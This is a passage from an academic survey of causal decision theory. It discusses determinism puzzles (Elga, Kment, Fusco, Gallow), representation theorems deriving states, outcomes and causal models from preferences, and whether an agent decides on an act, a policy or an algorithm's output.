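The other problem, which we can call the 1900 problem, has the same options and credences. Let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900, together with D, entails that she raises her hand. She badly wants H to be true, and she also slightly prefers to keep her hand down.

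| 1900 problem | H true | H false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise hand | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Keep hand down | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

This is Newcomb's problem with the state of the world in 1900 in place of the opaque box. The agent can't affect that state, and keeping her hand down is better by 1,000 in both columns. A causal decision theorist therefore thinks she should raise her hand in the law bet and keep it down in the 1900 problem.

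We can see why no single supposition rule gives both answers by writing down the probabilities it assigns when she supposes each act. Two of these probabilities must be zero, because if D is true, H must be true if she raises her hand and false if she keeps it down.

| | H and D | H, not D | D, not H | neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposing she raises it | a | b | 0 | c |
| Supposing she keeps it down | 0 | d | e | f |

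1. In the law bet, raising her hand wins with probability a, and keeping it down wins with probability d + f. Raising it is better only if a is greater than d + f.
2. In the 1900 problem, keeping her hand down should be better however small the bonus for doing so. This requires that H be at least as probable on the supposition that she keeps it down, so d must be at least a + b.
3. But if d is at least a + b, then d + f is at least a, which contradicts step 1.

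To get the right answer in the 1900 problem, the agent has to keep H likely while supposing that her hand stays down. H is compatible with her hand staying down only if D is false. The supposition therefore makes D unlikely, which makes denying D a good bet.

Elga also describes a more basic conflict, adapting an argument that Toby Solomon published in 2019. Solomon requires that supposing an act should not change the probability of anything the agent can't influence. Suppose H and D both keep their probabilities whichever act is supposed. Given a raised hand, D entails H, so D can't be more probable than H. Given a lowered hand, D and H exclude each other, so their probabilities add up to at most 1. The probability of D is therefore at most one half, but the agent thinks D is more likely than not.

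So at least one of the assumptions must be rejected, and Elga thinks there are viable ways to reject each of them. One could reject the bet on D by holding that people do influence the laws. Adam Bales has some sympathy for this, on the view that laws merely summarise what happens. Or one could follow Dorr, hold the laws fixed, and let the past depend counterfactually on the present. The agent should then raise her hand in the 1900 problem. This is an odd recommendation for a causal decision theorist to make, but it is also odd for the agent to care about H. Kment's modified bet is harder to dismiss, because the agent in it only wants money.

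### Is the agent facing a decision at all?

In a 2016 review of Ahmed's book, Joyce responds that if D is true, the agent isn't really making a decision, because one of her apparent options is impossible. He concludes that she can ignore the possibility that D is true and consider only what would happen if it is false.

Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, explain how Joyce avoids the conclusion that nobody in a deterministic world ever makes a decision. For Joyce, whether someone faces a decision depends on how we frame the problem. Someone choosing whether to carry an umbrella can use "rain" and "no rain" as her states, and neither determines what she does. Suzie, who is choosing between bets, can't use states like these because her winnings depend on a proposition that determines which bet she takes.

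Caring about such a proposition doesn't seem to stop her choice from being a decision. She still doesn't know which bet she will take, and some choices in such cases are plainly better than others. Sandgren and Williamson describe a choice between A1 and A2 with three possible states. One state determines that the agent takes A2 and gets 100. The other two determine that the agent takes A1, with a payoff of −100 in one and 200 in the other. Barbara is almost certain that the −100 state holds, and Ian is almost certain that the 200 state holds. Barbara should take A2 and Ian should take A1, but if neither faces a decision, the theory yields no recommendation for either of them.

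Ignoring the deterministic possibilities can also lead to bad decisions. Kment imagines someone who is very confident of determinism and has to bet on whether it is true.

| | Determinism true | Determinism false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on determinism | win $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Bet against it | lose $1,000,000 | win $1 |

If she considers only the right-hand column, she will bet against determinism for the sake of $1, although she expects to lose $1 million. Joyce did not discuss this case, but his reasoning seems to lead to the same choice.

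### Setting some outcomes aside

Sandgren and Williamson accept that these are real decisions and change how we evaluate the options. In their main example, Simone is convinced that determinism is true. She can bet on a proposition about the past that she gives a credence of 0.99. She wins a car worth $10,000 if it is true and loses $10 if it is false. But she knows that if it is true, the laws determine that she won't bet. The ordinary causal calculation gives the bet a value of 0.99 × 10,000 − 0.01 × 10, or about $9,900, even though the proposition is false if she bets, so she can only lose $10.

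They call their alternative Selective Causal Decision Theory. For each option, the agent first sets aside any state in which taking that option would require a violation of the laws. She then scales up her credences in the remaining states so that they add to 1, and calculates expected utility as usual. Simone sets aside the state in which she bets and wins, so betting is worth −$10 and refusing is worth $0. For Suzie, Bet 1 is worth −$1 and Bet 2 is worth $1. In an ordinary Newcomb problem the agent has no states to set aside, so she still takes both boxes.

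This gives the wrong answer in the scientist's case, which *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* treats separately. One of its proposals is to allow impossible worlds, in which the past and the laws are as they actually are but the agent does something they rule out. It borrows this idea from Daniel Nolan, who holds that some impossible worlds are much closer to ours than others. For example, a world in which Hobbes secretly squared the circle is closer than one in which every proposition is true. The scientist would then be right to endorse L exactly when L is true.

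Impossible worlds also avoid Elga's proof, because they allow non-zero numbers where his table has zeros. H and D can both keep their probabilities, so the agent can bet on D and still keep her hand down in the 1900 problem. But impossible worlds alone give Suzie the wrong advice, since P would stay fixed as well. The full theory therefore needs both parts, and Kment objects that they don't form a unified solution.

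He also gives a counterexample. Suppose that someone certain of determinism is deciding whether to raise her arm, and P is the proposition that yesterday's state and the actual laws entail that she won't. Yesterday someone tossed a coin with a 40% chance of heads. Raising her arm wins $1 if P is true or the coin landed heads. Keeping it down wins $1 if P is true and the coin landed tails. If she raises her arm, P is false, so she wins only with heads (40%). If she keeps it down, P is true, so she wins with tails (60%), and she should therefore keep it down. But each act is compatible with both winning and losing, so on Kment's reading of the theory there is no outcome to set aside. Raising her arm then has the higher expected value, 0.6p + 0.4 compared with 0.6p, where p is her credence in P.

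Sandgren and Williamson could avoid this by using four states, one for each combination of P and the coin toss. Setting aside the impossible combinations would then give the correct values, 0.4 and 0.6. But they define states as hypotheses about which outcome each act would have, and these hypotheses don't always distinguish P being true from P being false. They would therefore need a further rule for how finely to divide the states.

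### Assuming that the act is possible

Kment starts from the principle that an agent should hold fixed everything her decision doesn't causally affect, including the past and the laws. To make this consistent, he has her evaluate each option on the assumption that it is compatible with all those facts. If she is certain that they determine her act, assuming that an option is compatible with them amounts to assuming that she takes it, and his theory gives the same values as evidential decision theory. If she is certain that they don't, it agrees with causal decision theory. Otherwise the value of an option is a weighted average of the values those two theories give it.

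This single principle gives the right advice to Suzie, to the scientist (on natural assumptions about her credences) and to the agent with the biased coin. But it changes the advice in Newcomb's problem if the agent is certain of determinism. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time and the agent's credence that the opaque box is full is one half. If she is certain that her act is undetermined, taking both boxes is better by the usual $1,000, even if she thinks the past made her act 99.99% likely. If she becomes certain of determinism, the values jump to those given by evidential decision theory, and taking one box is better by $979,000. Kment replies that the jump isn't surprising, since the relevant conditional credences jump too.

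A more serious worry is that even a very small credence in determinism changes the advice. Suppose the agent is equally likely to take one box or two, and the figures above apply in each case. By Kment's formula, she should take one box if her credence in determinism is above about 0.2%. Few people could rule out determinism with that much confidence. A causal decision theorist who accepted this theory would therefore have to give up two-boxing in practice, although the argument for a causal theory rested largely on its recommending two boxes.

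### Fusco's changing credences

In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco (2023) defends both verdicts that Elga's causal decision theorist wants. She accepts the proof but denies that the agent must evaluate her options with the same credences in both problems. As an agent deliberates, she becomes more confident about what she will do and, if she trusts a predictor, about what it predicted. Fusco treats the laws as a predictor of this kind.

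She illustrates this with a woman in Hoboken, New Jersey, who can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. A very good predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if it predicted that she would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if it predicted that she would go. She starts out 75% confident that she will stay, so staying is worth $7.50 and going is worth $3.75. In a separate problem, she gets $20 if the predictor expected her to stay, whatever she does, and another $5 if she goes. Going is then better by $5 at any credence. On Brian Skyrms's theory of deliberation, she becomes more and more confident of staying in one problem and of going in the other. She begins both with the same credences but doesn't end with them. (Fusco's own version would also let her go to Secaucus for the $15, because by the time she arrives she will be sure that going was better.)

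Similarly, the agent in the law bet can become confident that she will raise her hand, and therefore that H is true. In the 1900 problem, she can become confident that she won't raise it, and therefore that H is false. If she faces both problems at once, her total payoff is the sum of the payoffs from each. Keeping her hand down then no longer has to be better in every column, so the causal theorist isn't committed to recommending it.

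This is a good reply to the proof as Elga states it, but the agent still has to compare her options at the end of each deliberation. Suppose her credence in D is 0.9 and she is certain that she will raise her hand in the law bet. Her credence that H and D are both true is therefore 0.9. To evaluate keeping her hand down, she has to suppose that one of them is false. If she holds the past fixed and gives up D, then denying D would be certain to win, whereas endorsing it has only a 90% chance. So she has to hold the laws fixed.

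In the 1900 problem, suppose she is certain that she will keep her hand down, so her credence that D is true and H is false is 0.9. If she holds the laws fixed while supposing that she raises it, H becomes at least 90% likely and raising her hand looks better by about 899,000. Here she has to hold the past fixed instead. So even if her credences can change, she still has to choose between the past and the laws. Fusco says her approach needn't settle whether the past or the laws would have been different. That is true of the New Jersey cases, where only the predictions matter, but not of the law bet, where the payoff depends on D itself.

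### Knowledge of the future

A related difficulty arises when an agent has information from the future, for example from a time traveller. Lewis thought such cases "much more problematic for decision theory than the Newcomb problems". In *Decision and Foreknowledge*, Gallow argues that they create no new problems for causal decision theory, and that some are instead problems for theories of supposition.

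Suppose someone can bet on a fair coin, winning $100 if it lands heads and losing $50 if it lands tails. A reliable oracle who has seen the future tells her it will land tails. If the probability of each outcome, were she to bet, is just the coin's chance of landing that way, then betting has an expected value of $25, and she should take a bet she knows she will lose. Gallow blames the supposition rule. He argues that because her bet has no influence on the coin, we should hold fixed how it actually lands as well as its chance, which gives betting an expected value of −$50.

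In another case, Santa has given a toy to one of two sisters and a lump of coal to the other. One sister has a decorative sticker to put on either present, and the oracle tells her that the present she will put it on contains the toy. Gallow thinks that where she puts it makes no difference to anything she cares about, however tempting it is to choose her own present, because the sticker doesn't affect what Santa did. The oracle's statement is also in the past, but she can't hold both it and Santa's choice fixed while supposing that she puts the sticker on the other present. Gallow holds Santa's choice fixed.

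Gallow can separate the two kinds of problem because he treats the supposition rule as an ingredient of the formula, alongside credences and desires. He counts any theory that multiplies the three together as a version of causal decision theory. This separation suits someone who wants a theory to be complete only for specified problems, since the description of such a problem includes what would follow from each option.

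It is much less helpful to someone who wants the theory to supply that description, because for her a problem with the supposition rule is a problem with the theory. Gallow partly meets this demand by requiring the rule to hold fixed whatever is causally independent of the choice. This works for the coin, but it can't work in Elga's problems if we consider only possible worlds. D and H are both causally independent of whether the agent raises her hand, so if both are true, the rule must hold both fixed. But there is no possible world in which both are true and her hand stays down.

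### Which comes first, the rule or the verdicts?

Ideally we would find the right supposition rule first and then use it to work out which choices are rational. Some of the arguments do this, such as Nolan's, which appeals to ordinary judgements about counterfactuals. It sounds equally wrong to say that if you had dropped a cup, the laws of physics would have been different, or that the Big Bang would have been. But these judgements favour keeping both the past and the laws, so we can't use them to decide which to give up if we want to stick to possible worlds.

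A complete theory of counterfactuals would still leave open whether those counterfactuals are the ones that matter for choice. Schwarz notes that Dorr's account, combined with Gibbard and Harper's formula, gives the recommendations that Ahmed prefers. Ahmed objects that a theory based on a non-causal kind of dependence shouldn't be called causal. Dorr answers that intuitions about Newcomb cases can motivate the theory without any particular view of causation, so the theory would rest at least partly on verdicts about cases.

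Most of the replies to Ahmed and Elga also rely on verdicts. Williamson and Sandgren choose "L" and "not L" as the scientist's states partly because they yield the common-sense answer. Kment has an independent argument for his principle, but he says the most important test is which theory better explains what it is rational to do. In the extreme case, which Elga mentions without endorsing, the agent uses different supposition rules in different problems, holding the laws fixed in the law bet and the past fixed in the 1900 problem. This gives the desired answers, but it isn't clear how to extend it to choices that combine features of both. Solomon considered and rejected a similar idea.

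A rule that we chose because it favours two-boxing can't give us an independent reason to two-box, even though it is reasonable to test rules against clear cases and the scientist's case is very clear. Other cases are less clear. Suppose Suzie is only 99% sure that P determines which bet she takes. Sandgren and Williamson say that they have no firm intuitions about a case like this, and their theory can be developed to recommend either bet. If she should set aside only outcomes that she is certain would violate the laws, she should take Bet 1. If high confidence is enough, she should take Bet 2. They also consider making what she sets aside depend on what she knows. Anyone who takes determinism seriously without being certain of it could face a case like this, and intuitions about what to do in it don't determine which rule is right.

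## Can states, outcomes and causal beliefs be derived from preferences?

If verdicts about cases don't settle what an agent should hold fixed, her own preferences might. Economists often infer people's beliefs and desires from their choices. Someone who would rather win $100 if it rains tomorrow than win $100 if a fair coin lands heads apparently thinks rain is more than 50% likely. If enough such preferences also revealed how an agent divides up the possibilities and her beliefs about what depends on what, nobody would have to stipulate these inputs for her.

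The main tool for deriving states, outcomes and causal beliefs from preferences is a representation theorem, a proof that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms chooses as if she were maximising expected utility with some probabilities and utilities. These theorems differ a great deal in what they take as given and what they derive.

### Savage's theorem and constant acts

Savage proved the best-known representation theorem. From preferences that satisfy his axioms, he derived a unique probability for every set of states and a utility for every outcome, unique apart from the choice of scale. But he assumed the states and outcomes, and that the agent has preferences over every function from states to outcomes. His omelette problem has two states and six outcomes, so there are 6 × 6 = 36 such functions, but only three of them describe acts available to the cook. Even preferences over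 all 36 would generally not determine the exact probabilities, and Savage's proof needs infinitely many states.

Some of these functions are constant acts, which yield the same outcome in every state. Savage ranks outcomes by ranking these acts, and uses the ranking to find utilities. One constant act would produce a six-egg omelette even when the sixth egg is rotten. In *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, Gaifman and Liu object that the cook would have to take this impossible act seriously enough to rank it alongside the possible ones.

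They prove that two constant acts are enough, as long as each act has only finitely many possible outcomes. Suppose these acts are getting nothing whatever happens and getting $500 whatever happens, with utilities of 0 and 1. Preferences over bets with only these prizes determine the agent's probabilities. Now take an outcome that is possible only in some states, such as arriving by plane at noon, which can't happen if the flight is cancelled. Suppose a traveller's bets show that she gives the flight a 0.8 probability of running, and she is indifferent between arriving by plane if it runs (and getting nothing otherwise) and a bet that pays $500 with probability 0.4. Arriving by plane then has a utility of 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5, and finding this doesn't require her to imagine arriving on a cancelled flight.

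This is an improvement, but Gaifman and Liu still start with states, outcomes and preferences over a very large set of acts. They also note that people usually reason in the opposite direction. The cook thinks about how likely the egg is to be rotten and how much he minds washing a saucer, and forms his preferences from that.

### Small worlds and the grain of outcomes

Savage limited his theory to small worlds. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, reports that Savage called it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply the theory anywhere else. Savage explained the limit with two proverbs, and *Making decisions in large worlds* uses them to define the two kinds of world. A world is small if it is always feasible to look before you leap, and large if there are some bridges that you can't cross until you come to them.

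On Binmore's reading, the restriction matters because Savage's axioms require only that an agent's choices be consistent with one another. Before the axioms apply, she has to consider everything she might learn and what she would then believe, and revise her gut feelings until they fit together. Savage revised his own answers this way when the economist Maurice Allais showed him that some of them were inconsistent. If the world is too large for her to finish this process, she may later come across a possibility she hadn't examined, and she could then reasonably change her mind in a way the axioms forbid.

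The outcomes in a small world also contain uncertainty. Suppose someone is buying things for a weekend with friends, and one of her outcomes is "own a tennis racket". This outcome is a gamble, because her friends might play tennis or go swimming. Suppose the racket has a utility of 10 if they play and 0 if they swim, and the chance of tennis is 0.9 if it is cool and 0.2 if it is hot. The racket's expected utility is then 9 in cool weather and 2 in hot weather, but Savage requires an outcome to have the same utility in every state.

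If hot and cool weather are equally likely, she might use the average, 5.5. This gives the right value for buying a racket. But suppose she can choose between something worth 2 for certain and a raffle ticket that wins her a racket only if it is hot. If she uses the average, the ticket is worth 0.5 × 5.5 = 2.75, so she should take it. If she refines the problem to include what her friends will do, the ticket is worth only 0.5 × 2 = 1, so she should refuse it.

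Joyce thinks that a verdict in a small world should survive this kind of refinement. He names the inability to handle small worlds as one of the two main problems with Savage's theorem, along with its reliance on constant acts (Joyce 1999, *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*). A theory in Jeffrey's style does better because the value it assigns to each combination of act and state is always the average of the values of the finer possibilities within it. The shopper can write 9 and 2 in her table, and adding columns for tennis and swimming won't change the verdict.

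Jeffrey's theory keeps an agent's verdicts consistent at different levels of detail, but only for possibilities to which she has already given probabilities. It doesn't help her notice one she has overlooked, such as that her friends might want to go hiking. Greco (2023), in *The small world's problem is everyone's problem*, argues that this limitation isn't unique to probabilistic theories, because their critics judge them by how they handle the grand world while praising a rival for how it handles small ones. An agent may also find that she has described her own values too coarsely. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) extends Jeffrey's framework to allow for this, and proves a parallel for refining values to the familiar result that free information is worth having.

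### States built from acts and outcomes

States can be constructed instead of stipulated. Schipper (2016), in *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty*, starts with a set of acts and a set of outcomes, and defines a state as any function that assigns an outcome to every act. The set of all these functions is the canonical state space. (Schipper found the idea in Gibbard and Harper, who credited it to Jeffrey.) Each state lists what would follow from every act, so it is one of Lewis's dependency hypotheses, for cases where every act has a definite outcome.

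Karni (2017), in *States of nature and the nature of states*, applies this to the omelette. The cook can inspect the egg by breaking it into the bowl, inspect it by breaking it into a saucer, or throw it away. Each inspection can have a good or a bad result, which gives four states, including two in which the inspections would disagree. If the cook is certain that both inspections are reliable, he gives those two states a probability of zero, and the remaining states are Savage's "good" and "rotten". Savage's table assumed that the inspections were reliable, whereas Karni leaves that judgment to the cook.

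In Newcomb's problem, each act has two possible payoffs, which makes four states.

| | Full either way | Empty either way | Full only if she takes one box | Full only if she takes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

The usual table has only the "either way" columns. In the other two, the box's contents depend on what the agent does. The third column covers backward causation. If she has credence q in it and divides the rest between the "either way" columns, she should take one box if q is above 0.001, the same threshold as before. If she also has credence r in the last column, she should take one box if q exceeds r by more than 0.001.

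The construction includes every pattern of dependence, so this time nobody has to think of backward causation and add it. Anyone who wants the usual table has to justify leaving two columns out.

However, the construction doesn't explain how to interpret the columns. The state "the prediction is right", used in the evidential calculation, has the same entries as "full only if she takes one box". But an agent can be 99% sure that the prediction is right while giving almost no credence to her choice affecting the box. To distinguish the two states, she has to read each column as a claim about what would happen under both choices, and she needs a supposition rule that defines "would". If she allowed backtracking, she could give the third column a credence of 0.99 and take one box.

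It is also hard to bet on these states. Karni points out that a patient who has an operation at one hospital never finds out how it would have gone at another. Similarly, an agent who takes one box and finds $1,000,000 can't tell from this whether the box would have been full if she had taken both. This makes measuring credences through bets awkward, since a bet on q might never pay out.

Schipper raises a further problem with constant acts. In his example, someone can own a firm or not, and can end up with $100 or $0. There are four states and therefore 2⁴ = 16 functions from states to outcomes. Only four of the 16 are coherent, meaning that they assign to every state an outcome that owning or not owning the firm would produce in that state. An act that pays $100 in every state is incoherent, because in one state the person gets $0 whether or not they own the firm. On the full canonical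 state space, every constant act is incoherent.

Robert Aumann raised a similar objection in a 1971 letter to Savage, using the example of an act that gives sunshine if it rains and rain otherwise. Savage replied that he found this fanciful but not nonsensical, and that he would live with such acts until something better came along. Schipper doubts that anything better has come along. We could exclude the incoherent acts or the states that produce them, but we would then have fewer preferences to infer the agent's beliefs from. Karni is more willing to rely on hypothetical choices. For instance, a man whose wife is seriously ill can imagine a treatment that would certainly save her. But Karni accepts that asking people about imaginary treatments is a departure from inferring beliefs from actual choices.

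An observer who gets the states wrong can also misjudge whether someone is rational. In an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are green or blue in an unknown proportion. Many people prefer a $100 bet on red to one on green, but prefer a bet on "green or blue" to one on "red or blue". If the only states are the three colours the drawn ball could be, these preferences violate Savage's axioms. But suppose someone doesn't quite trust the experimenter and treats the urn as if it held 30 balls of each colour, plus one extra ball that pays only on bets on "red" and "green or blue". The four bets are then worth about $34 for red, $33 for green, $67 for "green or blue" and $66 for "red or blue", so these preferences maximise expected value.

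### Choices as programs

The canonical state space still requires a list of outcomes. Blume, Easley and Halpern (2009), in *Constructive Decision Theory*, try to do without one. They observe that real choices, such as buying 100 shares of IBM, don't come with specified states and outcomes. In their theory, the agent has preferences over simple programs built from lists of basic choices and yes-or-no tests. One such program is "if the broker recommends IBM, buy 100 shares of IBM; otherwise buy 100 shares of Google".

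Blume and colleagues' main axiom is cancellation. If two lists of programs lead to the same basic choices the same number of times, however the tests turn out, then the agent can't prefer every program on one list to its counterpart on the other. So if two programs differ only in what they do when a test comes out "yes", her preference between them can't depend on what they both do when it comes out "no". Blume and colleagues prove that if her preferences satisfy a suitable form of this axiom, there is a set of states, a set of outcomes, and probabilities and utilities (several sets of them if she can't compare every pair of programs) such that she prefers whichever program has the higher expected utility. The states and outcomes are part of the representation, just like the probabilities.

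This framework can represent people who respond to how a problem is worded. In one experiment, people chose between surgery and radiation therapy for lung cancer. When the figures gave the number of patients who survived, 18% preferred radiation. When equivalent figures gave the number who died, 44% did. Both versions describe the same acts in Savage's framework, but in this one "90 out of 100 live" and "10 out of 100 die" are different tests, so an agent who doesn't notice that they are equivalent can respond to them differently without violating the axioms.

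But the representation is far from unique. Suppose an agent has two basic choices, a and b, and one test, t. She ranks a highest, then "a if t, otherwise b", then "b if t, otherwise a", and b lowest. This shows that she prefers a to b and thinks t more likely than not, but a probability of 0.51 for t fits her ranking as well as 0.99 does. The outcomes can also be chosen in many ways. In the proof, Blume and colleagues let the value of an outcome vary with the state, then redescribe the outcomes so that their values no longer do. They conclude that talk of beliefs and desires makes sense here only if something outside the theory justifies the choice of outcomes.

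### Recovering a causal model

The states in constructive decision theory have no causal structure. *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Making*, Halpern and Piermont's later version of *Subjective Causality*, adds causal structure by changing what the agent chooses between. The paper starts with a list of variables and their possible values. Factors outside the model determine some of the variables, called exogenous, and equations determine the rest. An act is an intervention that sets one or more of the non-exogenous variables, or a program that makes such an intervention depend on a test.

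In their example, the US Federal Reserve can set interest rates high or low. High rates keep inflation low but reduce employment unless the economy is growing fast. High employment adds 2 to utility and high inflation subtracts 1. High rates therefore have a utility of 2 if growth is fast and 0 if it is slow, while low rates have a utility of 1 in both cases. The Fed should prefer high rates if it thinks fast growth is more than 50% likely.

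Halpern and Piermont derive the causal model from preferences. Suppose the Fed is indifferent between raising rates and raising rates while also forcing inflation down by some other means. If it cares about inflation, this suggests that it already expects higher rates to bring inflation down. Halpern and Piermont use such indifferences to work out the model's equations. They prove that an agent's preferences can be represented by a causal model, a probability for the exogenous variables and a utility function if and only if those preferences satisfy five axioms.

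| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Cancellation | The condition from constructive decision theory, applied to interventions |
| Model uniqueness | Given the exogenous variables, the agent has no doubt about the values of the others. |
| Definiteness | After any intervention, every other variable has some value such that also setting it to that value would make no difference to her. |
| Centredness | Setting variables to the values they already have doesn't change any others. |
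| Recursivity | Influence never runs in a circle. |

More than one causal model can fit the same preferences. Suppose a gardener thinks that a fertiliser will turn her white flowers blue. If she likes blue and pink flowers equally, and prefers both to white, she has the same preferences as she would if she thought it would turn them pink. To rule this out, Halpern and Piermont strengthen definiteness so that exactly one value of each variable would make no difference to her.

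Model uniqueness may seem too strong, since people are often unsure what causes what. Halpern and Piermont reply that the model can include an extra exogenous variable that works as a switch. If the Fed isn't sure that interest rates affect inflation, the switch can turn that influence on or off. They admit that this may not suit cases where the list of variables is already fixed.

Schenone (2018), in *Causality*, proves a rival theorem in a framework closer to Savage's. The theorem yields a unique causal graph, with arrows from causes to effects, that fits the probabilistic independences in the agent's beliefs. Halpern and Piermont recover equations as well as arrows. They also let the agent care directly about the results of her interventions instead of separating states from outcomes.

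### Joyce and the kind of supposition

Joyce also thinks that "no decision theory is complete" without a representation theorem. But he thinks it is a mistake to try to derive beliefs from preferences alone, so his theorem starts with two rankings. One compares how likely things are on various suppositions, such as rain supposing that the wind changes and snow supposing that it doesn't. The other compares how desirable things are on various suppositions.

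Joyce's axioms require each of an agent's preference rankings to be consistent. They also require that supposing something she is already certain of changes nothing, that she follows the same rules of rationality with or without a supposition, and that no supposition changes her basic desires. From rankings that satisfy these axioms, Joyce derives a unique probability for each proposition on each supposition, and utilities that are unique apart from the choice of scale.

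Joyce needs the rankings to cover a very rich set of propositions, but he thinks this is defensible if we require only that an agent could extend her actual opinions to such a set without becoming irrational. He doesn't think we can defend constant acts this way, and he makes this objection to an earlier theorem by Gibbard, which adds causal conditions to Savage's axioms. Armendt's theorem doesn't use constant acts, but it assumes that for any two events there is an act that could make up for the difference between them. Joyce challenges this assumption by asking what act would leave someone indifferent between an asteroid destroying all life in five minutes and a thousand years of peace.

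Joyce designed his theorem to suit both evidential and causal decision theory. Evidential and causal theorists make different suppositions in Newcomb's problem, but both can satisfy all of his axioms. To get evidential decision theory, we add a condition that makes supposition work like ordinary conditional probability. To get causal decision theory, we add whatever conditions we think a causal supposition should meet, which depend on how we analyse causal judgements. Joyce says that such requirements are always imposed "on top of" the other requirements.

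Joyce's theorem therefore takes the supposition rule as given. Two causal theorists who disagree about whether to hold the past or the laws fixed can each apply the theorem to their own suppositions. Joyce also questions whether Armendt's test for suitable K's captures anything causal, because it mentions only indifference between options under various suppositions.

### Whose menu, and whose causal beliefs?

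All these results depend on a menu of choices that someone has already specified. For Savage it is a set of functions, for Blume and colleagues a list of basic choices and tests, and for Halpern and Piermont a list of variables that the agent can set. The menu has to be much larger than the one the agent really faces. In Newcomb's problem, suppose she is about to take both boxes and the opaque box is empty. To find out whether she thinks her choice affects the contents, we could ask how much she would pay to have someone fill the opaque box if she switched to taking only that box. She should pay nothing if she thinks that switching would fill it anyway, but up to $1,000,000 if she thinks the contents are already fixed.

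But filling the box isn't one of her options. She can only take one box or both, and we learn very little from which she prefers. If she is a causal decision theorist who takes both, we learn only that q doesn't exceed r by more than 0.001. If she takes one, she might be an evidential decision theorist, so we can't conclude that she thinks her choice affects the box. To learn more, we have to ask about choices she will never face, and someone has to decide which choices to ask about.

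An agent who wants guidance can't start by deriving her causal beliefs from her preference between the options, because she needs those beliefs to work out which option to prefer. She can still use preferences she is sure of to help work out ones she is unsure of, as Savage did when he revised his answers to Allais's questions. For example, if she would pay $1,000,000 to have the empty box filled, she shouldn't also say that switching to one box would fill it.

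Halpern and Piermont call an agent who satisfies their axioms "causally sophisticated" and offer this sort of consistency as a benchmark of rationality. It rules out someone who thinks that two variables each influence the other, but someone who is certain that taking one box fills the opaque box can satisfy it. Her equation makes the contents depend on her choice, and from this she correctly concludes that she should take one box. The theorem gives her a causal model that fits her preferences perfectly, just as it does for a two-boxer whose model has no such dependence.

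Binmore makes the same point about probabilities. A roulette player who feels lucky can bet consistently, and Savage's axioms will then give her subjective probabilities that differ from the wheel's true frequencies. We could show her she is wrong by recording a few thousand spins. Similarly, we could test the one-boxer's model by using a coin toss to determine how many boxes each person takes. We would toss the coin after the being has filled or not filled the opaque box. If the box was full equally often for heads and tails, the one-boxer would have good reason to change her equation. But Halpern and Piermont's five axioms apply only to her preferences at a single time, so she could ignore the result and still satisfy them all.

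## Is the thing decided an act, a policy or the output of an algorithm?

The coin-toss experiment would show what follows from taking one box, but a one-boxer could object that it tests the wrong thing, because a toss that comes after the prediction determines only what people do with the boxes. Suppose that, before the prediction, the experimenter instead randomly gives each person a lasting disposition to take one box or two. If the being reads these dispositions with 99% accuracy, the opaque box will be full for 99% of the people disposed to take one box and for 1% of the others.

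Matt MacDermott, Tom Everitt and Francesco Belardinelli describe both kinds of experiment in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*. Assigning acts at random measures the causal effects of an act, and assigning dispositions at random measures the causal effects of a policy. (An agent in Newcomb's problem observes nothing relevant before choosing, so her policy is to take one box or to take both.) To use either result, a causal decision theorist has to know whether the agent is deciding on an act or a policy.

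### Three places to intervene

Salamon (2009), in *Why Pearl helps reduce "could" and "would"*, applies Pearl's rule for interventions at three different points. The rule works for any variable in a causal graph, so anyone building an agent around it has to choose which variable represents the agent's decision.

| What the agent intervenes on | Newcomb's problem | One-off prisoner's dilemma with a similar agent |
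|---|---|---|
| Its action | takes both boxes | defects |
| Its innards, the physical circuitry between its senses and its actions | takes one box | cooperates only if having cooperative innards would physically cause the other agent to cooperate |
| The output of the algorithm it runs | takes one box | cooperates if the other agent is likely enough to be running the same algorithm |

An agent that intervenes on its action has to treat the being's prediction as independent of what it does, while one that intervenes on its innards doesn't, because the being scanned those innards before filling the box. But the second agent still has to treat its innards as independent of anything they don't physically affect, including the innards of a similar agent elsewhere. The last row comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, which adds a mathematical computation to the graph, with arrows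 to everything that carries it out or accurately predicts its result.

### A prisoner's dilemma between copies

Suppose two computers in separate rooms run the same deterministic program on the same input. Each must cooperate or defect, neither can affect the other, and each one's utility depends only on its own points.

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

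If the agent intervenes on its act, and p is its credence that the copy cooperates, the values are:

- Cooperate: 2p + 0 × (1 − p) = 2p
- Defect: 3p + 1 × (1 − p) = 2p + 1

Defecting is better by one point whatever p is. The agent may know that the copy will make the same choice. But the intervention cuts the link between the program and the act, so this knowledge can't make p higher for one option than for the other.

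If the agent intervenes on the output of the program that both computers run, both acts change together:

- Cooperate: 2
- Defect: 1

The output doesn't have to control the copy perfectly. Suppose that, with probability e, a fault makes the copy do the opposite of what the program returns. Cooperating is then worth 2(1 − e) and defecting is worth 3e + (1 − e), or 1 + 2e, so cooperating is still better if e is below one quarter.

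An evidential decision theorist who is certain that the copies will match also calculates 2 and 1, but she does so because her own act would be evidence about the copy's. Both calculations above are causal in form and use the same payoffs and rule. They lead to different advice because the agent sets a different variable in each.

### The act at the moment of choice

For Lewis and Joyce, the agent chooses an act and should judge it by what it would bring about from now on. If a small miracle made one computer cooperate with its copy, the miracle would affect only that computer, and the copy would still do whatever it was going to do. Barnett reports in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action* that Joyce allows that an agent in Newcomb's problem may wish she had the options of someone who takes one box, but the wish doesn't make those options available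 to her.

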